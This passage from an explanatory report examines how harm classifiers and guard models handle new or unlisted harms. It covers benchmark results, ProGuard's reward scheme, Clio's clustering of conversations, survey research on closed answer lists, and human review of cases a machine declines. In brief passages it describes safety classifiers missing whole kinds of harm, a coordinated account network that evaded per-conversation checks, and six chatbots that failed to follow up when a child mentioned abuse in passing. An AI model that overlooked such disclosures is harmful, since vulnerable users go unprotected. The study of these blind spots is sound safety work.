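Withholding a topic made almost no difference for three of the four topics. The model had evidently learned something general about harmful requests, and some withheld topics also closely resembled topics that remained in the training data. When disinformation was withheld, for example, the model still trained on prompts about causing material harm through misinformation.

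Copyright probably has no such related topic. A request for the full text of a novel contains no threatening words, and even the fully trained model was worse at highlighting the unsafe words in copyright prompts than in prompts on any other topic. If the copyright test contained only unsafe prompts, an F1 of 62.2 means that the model caught about 45% of them, compared with 77% when it had trained on the topic. So a classifier will probably catch a new harm that sounds like an old one, but it may miss one made up of ordinary requests.

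Guard models can also miss known types of harm in data from new sources. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines nine datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 prompts, conversations and records of AI agents' actions. Three language models labelled each item using one list of 15 harms, and people settled the labels for the 12,327 items on which the models disagreed. Mo and colleagues trained guard models on seven of the nine sources, then tested them on new items from those seven and on the two held-out sources. The table shows F1 scores for three of the models. RouteGuard, the team's own design, uses a router to send each item to one or more small specialised models.

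| Model | Spotting harm, familiar sources | Spotting harm, held-out sources | Naming the category, familiar sources | Naming the category, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 71.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 70.4 | 46.4 |
| RouteGuard 8B | 91.5 | 66.3 | 72.2 | 53.0 |

The results show how much a guard model's performance can fall when people write differently, as someone reporting a new problem may well do. They don't cover new harms, because the list of harms stayed the same throughout.

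Most of this fall does not show up in accuracy, because few of the held-out items were harmful. The reported scores imply a share of about 15% to 24%, so a program that called every item harmless would have been right at least 76% of the time. Qwen3Guard 8B was right about 81% of the time but caught at most about 35% of the harmful items.

Guard models cover even listed harms unevenly. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested them on categories taken from platforms' own safety policies, found that results differed widely between categories, and concluded that developers had neglected some of them.

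### A harm that the lists left out

These tests all use harms that already had names. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) looked for an unnamed harm. They read the definitions of 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks, including those used by Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool. Of the 144 definitions that were clear enough to classify, 104 describe what a model produces, 25 describe what a user intends, and 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers harm that another person is doing to the user.

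Their example is a child who asks a chatbot for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Many of the taxonomies include child abuse, but as something a chatbot must not depict or encourage. The girl's message does neither, so a guard model that applies these definitions correctly will label it safe.

Egal and Taskin also sent five invented messages to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. They based the messages on research showing that children often disclose abuse indirectly and in the middle of another conversation. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that child-interviewing specialists recommend. When the message was about a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, all six chatbots recognised the harm and refused. None reached that level when a child mentioned her own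 situation in passing. The test was small, with one reply per chatbot to each message, and the two researchers were the only judges. Because it tested chatbots rather than guard models, the reading of definitions is better evidence about guard models.

Egal and Taskin point out that adding a category would not be enough. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a sensitive detector would flag thousands of ordinary remarks, which is the base-rate problem again. The flag would also not lead to a useful response, because every classifier they examined exists to block, filter or refuse, and blocking the girl's message would leave her worse off. Notifying a parent could be dangerous if the parent is the abuser. Someone would have to design a response to this harm as well as a category for it.

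### Recognising that the list has no place for a harm

A guard model that detects a harm may still assign it to the wrong category. Before any training on GuardZoo's list of categories, Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 69.9 for detecting harm and 13.8 for naming the category, partly because its own categories are different.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *ProGuard* whether models recognise harms missing from a list of harm categories. They deleted a random half of the categories and showed a model harmful text or images. The model had to decide whether the harm fit any remaining category and, if not, propose a name for the missing one.

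They ran this on seven test sets. In deciding whether a harm fit the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores between 15 and 43, and GPT-4o-mini between 32 and 57. ProGuard-7B, a guard model that Yu and colleagues trained for the task, scored between 57 and 68. The table shows the three models' results on one of the sets, Aegis 2.0, which consists of text.

| Task on Aegis 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | ProGuard-7B |
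|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a prompt is harmful (F1) | 82.0 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| Choose the right category from the full list (accuracy) | 63.2 | 57.6 | 49.0 |
| Decide whether a harm fits the halved list (F1) | 31.8 | 35.7 | 63.6 |
| Name the missing category (0 to 100) | 15.8 | 0.6 | 20.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and ProGuard detect harm about equally well, so an ordinary safety test would not distinguish them. But when a harm's category is missing from the list, the two commercial models usually put the harm in one of the remaining categories. ProGuard does this less often, although it is the worst of the three at choosing from the full list. The two commercial models are now old, and newer ones may do better, as they did on exam questions with the right answer removed.

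ProGuard's best F1 score, 68, may be only one point higher than a program would get by calling every harm unlisted. Such a program would score 67 if half the test items belong to deleted categories and the F1 score treats unlisted harms as the class to find. ProGuard does not simply reject everything, since it chose the right category for 77% of the harmful texts in Yu and colleagues' own dataset when the list was complete. Still, an office that relied on it would get many false rejections, forced fits or both.

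### What the training rewards

Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In each example they changed the list of categories in the prompt, sometimes deleting the correct one. An answer in the wrong format earned nothing. Otherwise the model earned 1 point for judging the user's request correctly as safe or unsafe, 1 for judging the reply, and up to 1 for the category. The category point worked as follows:

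| Situation | Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is on the list | Right category | 1 |
| Harm is on the list | Wrong category | 0.5 |
| Harm is on the list | "Not on the list" | 0 |
| Harm is not on the list | Any listed category | 0 |
| Harm is not on the list | "Not on the list", with a proposed name | 0.5 to 1, depending on the name |

To score a proposed name, Yu and colleagues wrote several synonyms for each category, such as "cruelty to animals" and "inhumane treatment of animals" for animal abuse. A program turns the proposed name and the synonyms into vectors and measures how similar they are. It subtracts 0.7 from the highest similarity and 0.6 from the average, then scales each result so that a perfect match gives 0.5. The larger result is added to a base score of 0.5. For example, a name with a highest similarity of 0.85 and an average of 0.66 gets results of 0.25 and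 0.075, so the model earns 0.75. Human experts comparing pairs of proposed names agreed with the ranking from these scores more than 80% of the time in every category.

The reward makes a forced fit and a false rejection equally bad, which few offices would want. Suppose the model would choose the right listed category 80% of the time and its proposed names earn 0.1 on average. If u is the chance that the harm is unlisted, choosing a category earns 0.9 × (1 − u) on average and answering "not on the list" earns 0.6 × u. The model therefore earns more by forcing a fit until u reaches 60%. At the invented complaints desk, a person took over when that chance reached about 9%. An operator who trained a model this way could change the reward values to reflect how bad each error is for it.

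The names also scored poorly. On the 0-to-100 scale, ProGuard-7B averaged between 6 and 33, Gemini 2.5 Flash between 4 and 36, and GPT-4o-mini below 9. A reviewer could use such a name as a hint about where to look, but adding it to a taxonomy without review would be a bad idea.

Deleting a category, like withholding an intent, only simulates a new one. ProGuard was trained on the harms in its own list, along with their names, and was then tested with some of the names missing. The synonyms for the other test sets were new to it, but the harms largely were not. The child's disclosure is a harder case because a model would first have to recognize that it describes a harm.

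### Categories that a model reads when it runs

A guard model that learned its categories in training usually needs new examples and more training before it can apply another one. Some newer models take their rules from the prompt, so an operator can add a category by writing a paragraph. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes one such model from a team at Alibaba. Its training covered 28 categories, and the operator can add others or change the existing ones. The first token it outputs is the category, and that token's probability serves as a confidence score. The operator can set a separate threshold for each category and ask for a written explanation when someone needs to review the decision.

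To make the model follow new rules, the team had another language model write rules for existing examples. Some rules reversed the original verdict, for instance by banning a harmless topic. The same text could be allowed under one set of rules and forbidden under another, so the model could not succeed by relying on what it had already learned about harm.

The team then compared it with other models on two tasks. The first added new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property, and the second widened or narrowed existing categories.

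| Model | New rule: recall | New rule: precision | Changed category: recall | Changed category: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B, answering at once | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning first | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning first | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |

The models were good at adding a category, but when an existing category changed, at least a third of every model's flags were wrong. This matters for intake systems because a new category often takes reports from an old one. When the CFPB added "Rental debt", for example, rent complaints no longer belonged under "Other debt". An operator who adds a category this way should therefore also test the neighbouring ones.

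Another approach is to train a separate small model for the new category. Mo and colleagues added five groups of harms to RouteGuard one at a time. For each, they trained a new specialist, left the existing specialists unchanged and retrained the router on 20% of the data. RouteGuard kept more of its ability to name categories than single models trained on each new group in turn, which lost some of what they had learned before. The specialist for harms by AI agents, such as deleting emails without permission, had an F1 of 94, compared with 81 for a single model of the same size. But this approach can start only after the office has collected labelled examples.

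Neither approach finds the new category. YuFeng-XGuard must assign a category that it learned or that the operator wrote, and none of these means "harmful, but not on the list". An operator could write one, although Tai and Li's experience with "Other" suggests that a category defined by what it excludes gives a model little basis for classification. The model can apply a category for a new harm only after someone has noticed and described that harm.

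### From a pile of reports to a new category

The usual way to look for new categories is to group unsorted reports by similarity and see which groups have no place in the taxonomy. Suppose an office wants to know what is in its "Other problem" pile. The procedure has six steps:

1. A language model reduces each report to a sentence or two about the problem, such as "A collector is demanding rent that the tenant does not owe". This removes names, greetings and digressions, which would otherwise affect which reports look alike.
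2. A second model turns each summary into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the vectors into groups.
4. A language model reads some of the reports in each group and writes a title and a description.
5. People read the groups, discard those that mix different problems or repeat an existing category, and decide which of the rest deserve a category.
6. A model applies the revised list to the old reports, so that the office can see when the problem began and how fast it is growing.

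Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude, is an early large-scale example. It follows the first four steps and then arranges the clusters in levels, so that an analyst can move from a few dozen broad topics to thousands of narrow ones. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics and checked whether it could recover the proportions. It put 94% under the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the grouping works, though real conversations don't come from a list of tidy topics as the artificial ones did.

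Anthropic used Clio to find activity that its existing checks had missed. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, found a coordinated network and removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio when it first let Claude operate a computer, because it did not expect its list of risks to be complete. In each case, authorised staff reviewed the suspicious clusters, and Anthropic did not act against accounts based on a cluster alone.

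Clustering can also show where a harm classifier is weak. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and with combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. An intake office could use the same comparison to find kinds of report that its sorter handles badly, although the model's ratings can be wrong too.

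### How good the automatic lists are

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *Move Fast and Mend Things*) used language models to build a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit posts. From 5.7 million posts dated January 2025 to June 2026, a model picked out 575,000 that described a harm or a worry about one. Without consulting existing taxonomies, the model extracted topics from summaries of these posts and repeatedly merged them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. It then assigned every post to these categories. The results included harms that are easy to overlook when categories are set from the top down, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

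Rowe and colleagues had people check the early steps. Two researchers judged 93% of a sample of 100 summaries to be factual and 96% to include the main harm. They also checked 50 posts the filter had accepted and 50 it had rejected. The filter had wrongly accepted 15 and wrongly rejected one, which they report as a recall of 97%.

That figure is too high for the whole collection, because the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 rejected posts described a harm, the filter lost about 100,000 such posts and kept about 400,000, so its recall was nearer 80%. The one-in-50 rate is based on a single error, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. Anyone using this method to look for new harms should check far more of the rejected posts, since an unfamiliar harm is most likely to be among them.

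Mukku, Nanda and Pyati (2026), in *TaxCE*, tested automatic taxonomy building on about four million CFPB complaints, whose categories people had chosen. Their method, developed at Amazon, takes the individual problems out of each complaint, groups them, merges duplicates and writes a definition for each topic. It then builds broader headings from the bottom up. A program scores the result on three measures and rebuilds the list if a score is too low:

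| Measure | What it means | TaxCE | Language model plus clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | How different the narrow topics are from one another | 87.1 | 76.2 |
| Exhaustivity | Share of extracted problems that are close enough to some topic | 80.5 | 60.3 |
| Granularity | Average similarity between each problem and its nearest topic | 78.2 | 62.5 |

The merging step matters most for keeping topics apart. Without it, exclusivity fell by about 14 points on average across the three collections that Mukku and colleagues tested, because the same problem appeared under several names. Three people also rated the lists for quality, usefulness and ease of navigation. TaxCE scored between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5, while the language model with plain clustering scored between 3.1 and 3.5.

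Even the better method left about a fifth of the problems in CFPB complaints without a close topic. Exhaustivity also weighs every problem equally, so a list that omits a harm found in one complaint in 10,000 loses only about a hundredth of a point. Because the measure relies on similarity, a new problem described in familiar terms may count as covered. Mukku and colleagues acknowledge that building the list from a sample saves money but risks missing uncommon topics. They did not compare their list with the CFPB's official one, so it is unclear whether the method would have found a gap such as rental debt before the Bureau did.

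Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) relied more on people in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, combining automatic topic discovery with expert judgement to sort public complaints to companies into 184 categories. They made the list to test chatbots and did not evaluate the list itself.

### The report that forms no cluster

All these methods look for repetition, so they can miss a grave problem that is reported only once. Clio discards small clusters by design to protect privacy, since a group of three conversations might identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that Clio would drop. The table shows how long it would take to receive 50 reports of a new harm at the invented desk, which gets 1,000 reports a day, and at an office that gets 18,000 a day, as the CFPB does.

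| How common the new harm is | 1,000 reports a day | 18,000 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 reports | 50 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 months | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 years | 9 months |
| 1 in a million | 137 years | 8 years |

A wait of a few weeks may be acceptable for a confusing fee, but not for a product that injures people. A regulator that already holds the complainants' names can lower the minimum, and Anthropic removes it when using Clio to look for abuse. Tamkin and colleagues still warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, including a single example of extreme misuse.

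Lowering the minimum doesn't help much because the clustering itself can hide a rare report. Clio uses k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the vectors and assigns every report to the nearest one. No report can be left out, so an unusual one is forced into a group where it does not belong. Suppose five reports of a new harm land in a cluster of 540 about late fees, and the model that names the cluster reads 20 of them. The chance that it reads any of the five is about 17%, and even then it would probably call the cluster "late fees".

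TaxCE groups its reports with HDBSCAN, a different algorithm that looks for dense regions and normally marks isolated points as noise. An office looking for new harms should read the reports marked as noise, which many users discard, because they are the least like any others. They are similar to the kinds seen once in a Good–Turing count. Reading them will not uncover a rare harm described in common words, because HDBSCAN will put that report in a dense cluster.

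Another remedy is to judge severity separately from category. A model can rate each report individually, as Claude did on a five-point scale in Clio, and the office can send every report with the highest rating to a person, however few others resemble it. The office has to instruct the model to rate how serious the harm is, regardless of who caused it or how the reporter describes it. Rowe and colleagues had their model record how severe each post's author seemed to consider the harm, which suits a study of opinion. On that measure, the girl who mentions her sore arm while asking about volcanoes would probably rank low.

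Egal and Taskin found a missing category without clustering any messages. They started from what child-protection researchers knew about how children disclose abuse and checked whether any list of categories covered it. An intake office could do the same by giving its taxonomy to people who work directly with the harms, such as social workers or debt advisers, and asking which of last year's worst cases they could not file under it.

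## Studies of people who report and people who review

Anyone who searches reports for missing categories sees only the ones people managed to submit, under the headings they chose. Survey researchers measured how much a list of options changes people's answers long before software sorted complaints. More recent experiments have tested the review stage, where a person decides a case that a machine has declined.

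### How a list changes the answer

In 1979 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published experiments in which comparable groups of people answered the same question either in their own words (the open form) or by choosing from a list (the closed form). Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe the results for a question about what people most prefer in a job. Interviewers using the closed form showed people a card with five options and asked which they most preferred. People could still name something else, but the interviewers didn't invite them to.

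| Answer | With the card | Without the card |
|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
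| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Only 1% of the people with the card gave an answer that was not on it, while nearly 60% of the people without the card did. So more than half of the people with the card would probably have answered differently without it, and almost none objected to it. An office that received only their answers would have had no reason to think its list was incomplete.

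Schuman and Presser suspected that they had written a bad list, so they wrote a new one based on the open answers and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted, up from a little over 40%. An office revises its list in roughly the same way when it builds new categories from the descriptions people enter under "other", and one round of revision may not be enough.

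The card also changed the apparent differences between groups. Among people who saw it, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference.

The open answers are not necessarily the truth, though. Schuman and Presser gave indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes describes people better than their own words do, perhaps because it reminds them of things they care about but would not think to mention. Geer's *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991) found that, on balance, open answers do reflect people's important concerns. Preferences are also vaguer than complaints, so a survey respondent is more likely to settle for "accomplishment" in place of "enjoyable work" than someone who owes no rent is to convince herself that her problem is a different one.

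People answer very differently when a survey explicitly lets them say they have no opinion. Schuman and Presser also asked about proposed laws that few people could have heard of, and 30% of respondents gave an opinion. When "no opinion" was an answer choice, 10% or fewer did. On other topics, first asking whether people had an opinion typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. Telling language models that a list might hold no right answer had a similar effect in the exam tests. A complaint form could ask "Does any of these describe your problem?" before it asks which one, although Schuman and Presser tested this kind of question on opinions, not on reports of harm.

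### Menus for reporting harm

People who report harmful content online choose from longer and less familiar lists of categories. In all the studies below, people rather than AI chose the category.

The advocacy group Women, Action and the Media (WAM!) collected reports of harassment on Twitter through a form with eight categories, including "Other". According to *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015), many people used the text box beside "Other" for harms that the form did not list, such as stalking, encouraging suicide and inciting others to harass someone. Many others used it because their case fit several categories and the form allowed only one choice. A count of the "Other" reports would therefore overstate how many described harms missing from the list.

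The one-category limit also bothered people in a survey about flagging posts. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) reports that some example posts broke several rules at once, and that some respondents who struggled to choose one category asked for a form that accepts several.

A missing option can make people misdescribe what happened. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (2021) compares the steps for reporting an intimate image shared without consent. One site had an option for this, while another offered only "Offensive", "Copyright" or "Other". On Twitter, people had to choose "It's abusive or harmful", then private information, then "hacked materials". A woman whose former partner posted a photograph she had sent him would have had to report it as hacked.

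People may also conclude from a list of categories that nobody wants to hear about their problem. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) examined the feedback forms of AI products. All the forms with preset options covered output quality, such as accuracy and tone, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and not always at the top level. The paper suggests that users may therefore not realise that the company wants reports of these problems. This is plausible and fits the survey results, but it is inferred from the design of the forms rather than from a count of missing reports.

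Even when the right category exists, people may not recognise it. In *Prompt template for a fictitious LLM agent in a content-flagging experiment* (2025), designers who tried existing reporting tools were unsure how to choose among labels such as "intellectual property violation" and "hate crime", which the tools did not explain clearly. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reproduces Facebook's German form for illegal content, which offers intellectual property, defamation, privacy and a catch-all for any law "not mentioned above". The form's example for the catch-all is hate speech, one of the best-known kinds of illegal content online.

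Adding an entry for every harm can also make reporting harder. In *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of safety settings for teenagers on social media, one participant paused at Instagram's reasons for reporting and said, "There's a lot of options here". On YouTube, another had to go through reasons, more specific reasons, a timestamp and a written description. Small studies like this show where people hesitate, but not how many give up. People who give up file no report, so even a careful review of reports filed under "other" will not find them.

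### What "other" does to people and to statistics

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied classifications of diseases, nursing work and race, including apartheid South Africa's racial categories. They argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable, but object that people stop noticing the choice once a classification is part of everyday systems. Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define residual categories as those that a classification system cannot formally represent. The definition covers people and problems for which a form has no box at all, as well as those put in a box marked "other".

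Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, points out that such boxes combine many different situations. Someone who ticks "none of the above" may have a problem that nobody has discovered yet, or one that they are ashamed or afraid to name. An answer that a clerk marks "incoherent" may come from someone who has Alzheimer's disease, is writing in a foreign language or is tired of surveys. Staff rarely look into the differences, because the box exists to let them get on with their main work.

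The effect of being classed as "other" depends on how many people share the category and whether they know about each other. Star compares a lone teenager in 1979 with Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer that later became known as a sign of AIDS, to someone who is "other" along with 20 million people. The teenager suffers alone, whereas a group of millions can become a social movement. When an office receives 40 similar complaints under "other", none of the 40 people know about the rest, but the office does and could tell them.

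The early history of AIDS also shows what can go wrong when people base a new category on the first cluster they notice. Doctors first saw the disease mainly in gay men, and one early name for it was "gay-related immune deficiency". Patients who did not match that description, such as health workers and people who had received blood transfusions, remained puzzling exceptions for several years.

Statisticians often decide whether something gets its own category only by how common it is. The official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 categories for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and it put jobs there because few people did them. Star notes that this rule would put the prime minister in a residual category, and a similar rule for diseases would do the same with a rare case of bubonic plague. Clustering software that drops small groups can overlook rare but important reports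 in the same way.

A residual category can also grow until it spoils the data. *Antipatterns in Software Classification Taxonomies* (2022) calls this a "sink category" and found that "Others" held half of the examples in one collection of software projects. In another, "Libs", "Utils" and "Misc" together held 30%. The paper's explanation is that some projects are hard to label and a vague category makes the job easier.

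The people in a large residual category may have a lot in common. In the 2000 US census, 97% of the people who ticked "Other" for race also ticked "Hispanic" for origin, according to research that *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) cites. By 2010 "Other" was the third-largest racial category. This overlap was visible because the census asked about origin separately. An office can look for similar patterns by checking which company, product or region people named elsewhere on the form in its "other" reports. Without a second answer like this, the label is hard to interpret. Of the 2,000 voters whom the tools in *Who Gets Counted?* could not label correctly, 60% had described their own race only as "Other".

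Bowker and Star worked from histories and interviews, so their account explains how residual categories can do harm but not how often they do.

### Why offices keep closed lists

Closed lists put everyone's answers in the same form and make them cheaper to process, according to Kalton and Schuman. Geer adds that closed questions became dominant in surveys because open ones were harder and more expensive to code, not because open ones measured opinion badly. Language models have weakened the cost argument, since they can now summarise and group thousands of written complaints cheaply.

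A stronger argument is that an office can tell whether debt complaints are rising only if "debt" covers the same things this year as last year. In a medical example from Bowker and Star, doctors stopped using the diagnosis of hysteria and distributed the patients among many other diagnoses, with nothing to connect the new records to the old ones. An office that splits a category can avoid this by applying the new list to its old reports as well.

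A new category can also hurt people who rely on the old ones. A 1997 US government directive let people choose more than one race in official data. Multiracial people and their families had marched in Washington for the change, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions important for policy.

Closed lists also give some legal certainty. Facebook's German form lists offences by their section in the criminal code, for example section 184b on child sexual abuse material. When someone selects that entry, the reviewer knows what they are alleging and which legal test to apply. With only a written description, the reviewer first has to work out the allegation. This is a good reason to keep the list, but not to drop the text box, since a reviewer can use both.

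### Judging the cases a machine declines

In learning to defer, a model uses an estimate of how often its reviewer is right. Researchers usually get this estimate from decisions that people made without a machine involved. Two experiments tested whether people decide the same way when they know a machine has passed them the case.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which can be hard to see if it is far away or camouflaged. They recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 pictures that an AI system had left undecided. The AI would have got half of these pictures wrong. Each person saw 20 pictures with each of the four kinds of message below. The last two figures are calculated from the averages in the paper.

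| Message beside the picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI declined to decide | 61.9% |
| The AI's label | About 56% |
| The AI declined, plus its label | About 59% |

Telling people that the AI had declined helped a little, perhaps because they expected a difficult picture and looked harder. Showing them the AI's label hurt overall, raising accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the label was right but lowering it by 8.7 when it was wrong. People were also more likely to follow the label when they were unsure of their own answer. For a report that fits no category, every label the sorter could suggest is wrong, so seeing its suggestion can only hurt a reviewer's accuracy.

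The reviewers' accuracy matters as much as the differences between messages. Volunteers labelling the whole collection were right about 96% of the time, but on these pictures people did only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the costs at the invented complaints desk, a reader who is right 96% of the time should receive any report for which the sorter's confidence is below 0.86. If that reader is right on only 62% of difficult reports, the threshold drops to 0.52. An operator who measures readers on ordinary reports will therefore escalate too many difficult ones, or expect too much from escalating them.

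People also tended to fail on the same pictures as the AI. Without seeing its label, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it would have got right and 50.5% of those it would have got wrong.

Bondi and colleagues did not expect their results to hold for every task, and a later medical experiment supports this view. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient could have any combination of these or none. The clinicians decided the first three cases alone. For the other six, one group saw the AI's estimate for every cause. The other group saw only correct estimates, with a message that the model "defers to you" in place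 of the wrong ones. The researchers also withheld a few correct estimates to imitate an imperfect system.

The table covers the decisions for which the AI's estimate was wrong or withheld.

| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician saw the AI's estimate | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred to the clinician | 55% | 42% | 41% |

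Wrong estimates misled the clinicians badly. Withholding them brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong estimates. The gap between 55% and 62% correct was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the causes for which the AI did show an estimate may have come to mind more easily.

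The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no group saw some of the estimates without being told that others were missing. The clinicians also always did the cases without AI first. Still, the result suggests a risk for reports that describe several problems. If a sorter labels a complaint "wrong charge" but leaves the customer's second problem, a rude employee, undecided, the reviewer may take the gap to mean there is no second problem. Bondi and colleagues' volunteers did not face this risk, because when the AI declined a picture, it declined the whole picture.

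In both experiments, every case had a correct answer among the options. A picture either had an animal in it or did not, and a clinician could correctly choose no treatment. The experiments therefore show how well people find the right answer among those on offer, but not whether people notice that a taxonomy lacks one. The closest evidence is from the Know-No reading questions, where people usually noticed that the right answer was missing, but they were reading simple stories and had no queue to work through.

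### Designing the escalation

Studies by Bondi and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues tested what a reviewer should see. An operator also has to decide who the reviewer is, how long they have and whom they can ask, but there is much less evidence to guide these choices.

| Design choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Tell the reviewer that the sorter declined | Tested on people; it helped with whole pictures, but clinicians missed more treatments when the AI withheld part of its answer |
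| Hide the sorter's suggested label | Tested on people; it helped with pictures, and hiding wrong estimates partly helped clinicians |
| Send reports to specialists or generalists | Calculation, plus indirect evidence from clinicians |
| Set a time limit | Advice and existing rules |
| Ask the reporter a question | Existing practice, plus tests with software agents |
| Check random confident decisions | Statistical reasoning |

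The earlier calculation favoured sending difficult reports straight to an expensive specialist, assuming somebody knew which one to choose. That assumption is reasonable for a report that could fit either of two headings, since an expert in either subject can probably settle it. A report that fits no category has no obvious specialist, so it probably belongs with a generalist who knows the whole taxonomy and has the authority to propose a new category. Bondi and colleagues, however, leave open how to work with several experts.

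Training seems to affect how much a machine's mistakes reduce people's accuracy. In the medical experiment, wrong estimates lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. When the AI deferred, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants regained 13 points and the physicians only 2. This suggests that hiding the sorter's guess is most useful when less experienced staff read the reports. However, Jabbour and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because the groups were too small for a firm test.

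Time limits involve a trade-off that neither experiment measured. A hurried reviewer can clear a difficult report by choosing the nearest category, which turns the escalation into a slower forced fit. Without a limit, the report may never get an answer. One solution is to make the deadline trigger something other than a category, such as a move to a senior reader. The CFPB similarly gives companies more time if they provide an interim explanation.

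The device regulators' coding guide recommends asking the reporter for missing details, and WAM! found that reporters pointed to several categories in later correspondence. Sending proposals back for correction also helped the software agents in the customer service tests. Real people may not reply, though, especially when they are upset, and the WAM! report notes that many people who report harassment are under great stress. Asking one specific question is probably better than sending a second form.

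Random checks are the only item in the table aimed at reports that the sorter filed with confidence, including new problems described in familiar words. They need large samples. If a reader checks 300 randomly chosen reports and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 180 mistakes a day at an office that files 18,000 reports daily. The reader should also choose a category before seeing the sorter's, because Bondi and colleagues' results suggest that a visible label would make the reader more likely to agree with it.

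### Workload, habit and consequences

Both reviewer experiments were short. Bondi and colleagues' volunteers spent 20 to 30 minutes on the task, and the clinicians read nine cases in about 20 minutes and could take breaks. Both also had a much higher share of difficult cases than a working system would. The AI had declined all 80 pictures, and half of the cases that clinicians read with AI had at least one estimate that was wrong or withheld. At the invented complaints desk, only one flag in seven was real. Readers there might begin to dismiss flags after a few weeks of false alarms, but neither experiment could show whether they would.

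Repeated exposure could also help. Clinicians who had used decision support software before missed treatments only 2 percentage points more often when the AI deferred than when they worked alone, compared with 13 points for clinicians who had not used it. The first group may have learned from experience how to interpret a deferral. But they were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, so something other than experience may explain the difference.

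The survey experiments have a different gap, because the respondents' answers had no consequences for them. A person who complains about a debt collector wants the collector to stop, so she has a reason to choose whichever category she thinks will get a response, even if another describes her problem better.

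## Records of consumer complaints

The CFPB publishes the category each person chose for their complaint and, with permission, what the person wrote, so its complaint database shows how people use a fixed list of categories when the outcome matters to them.

### People do the first sorting

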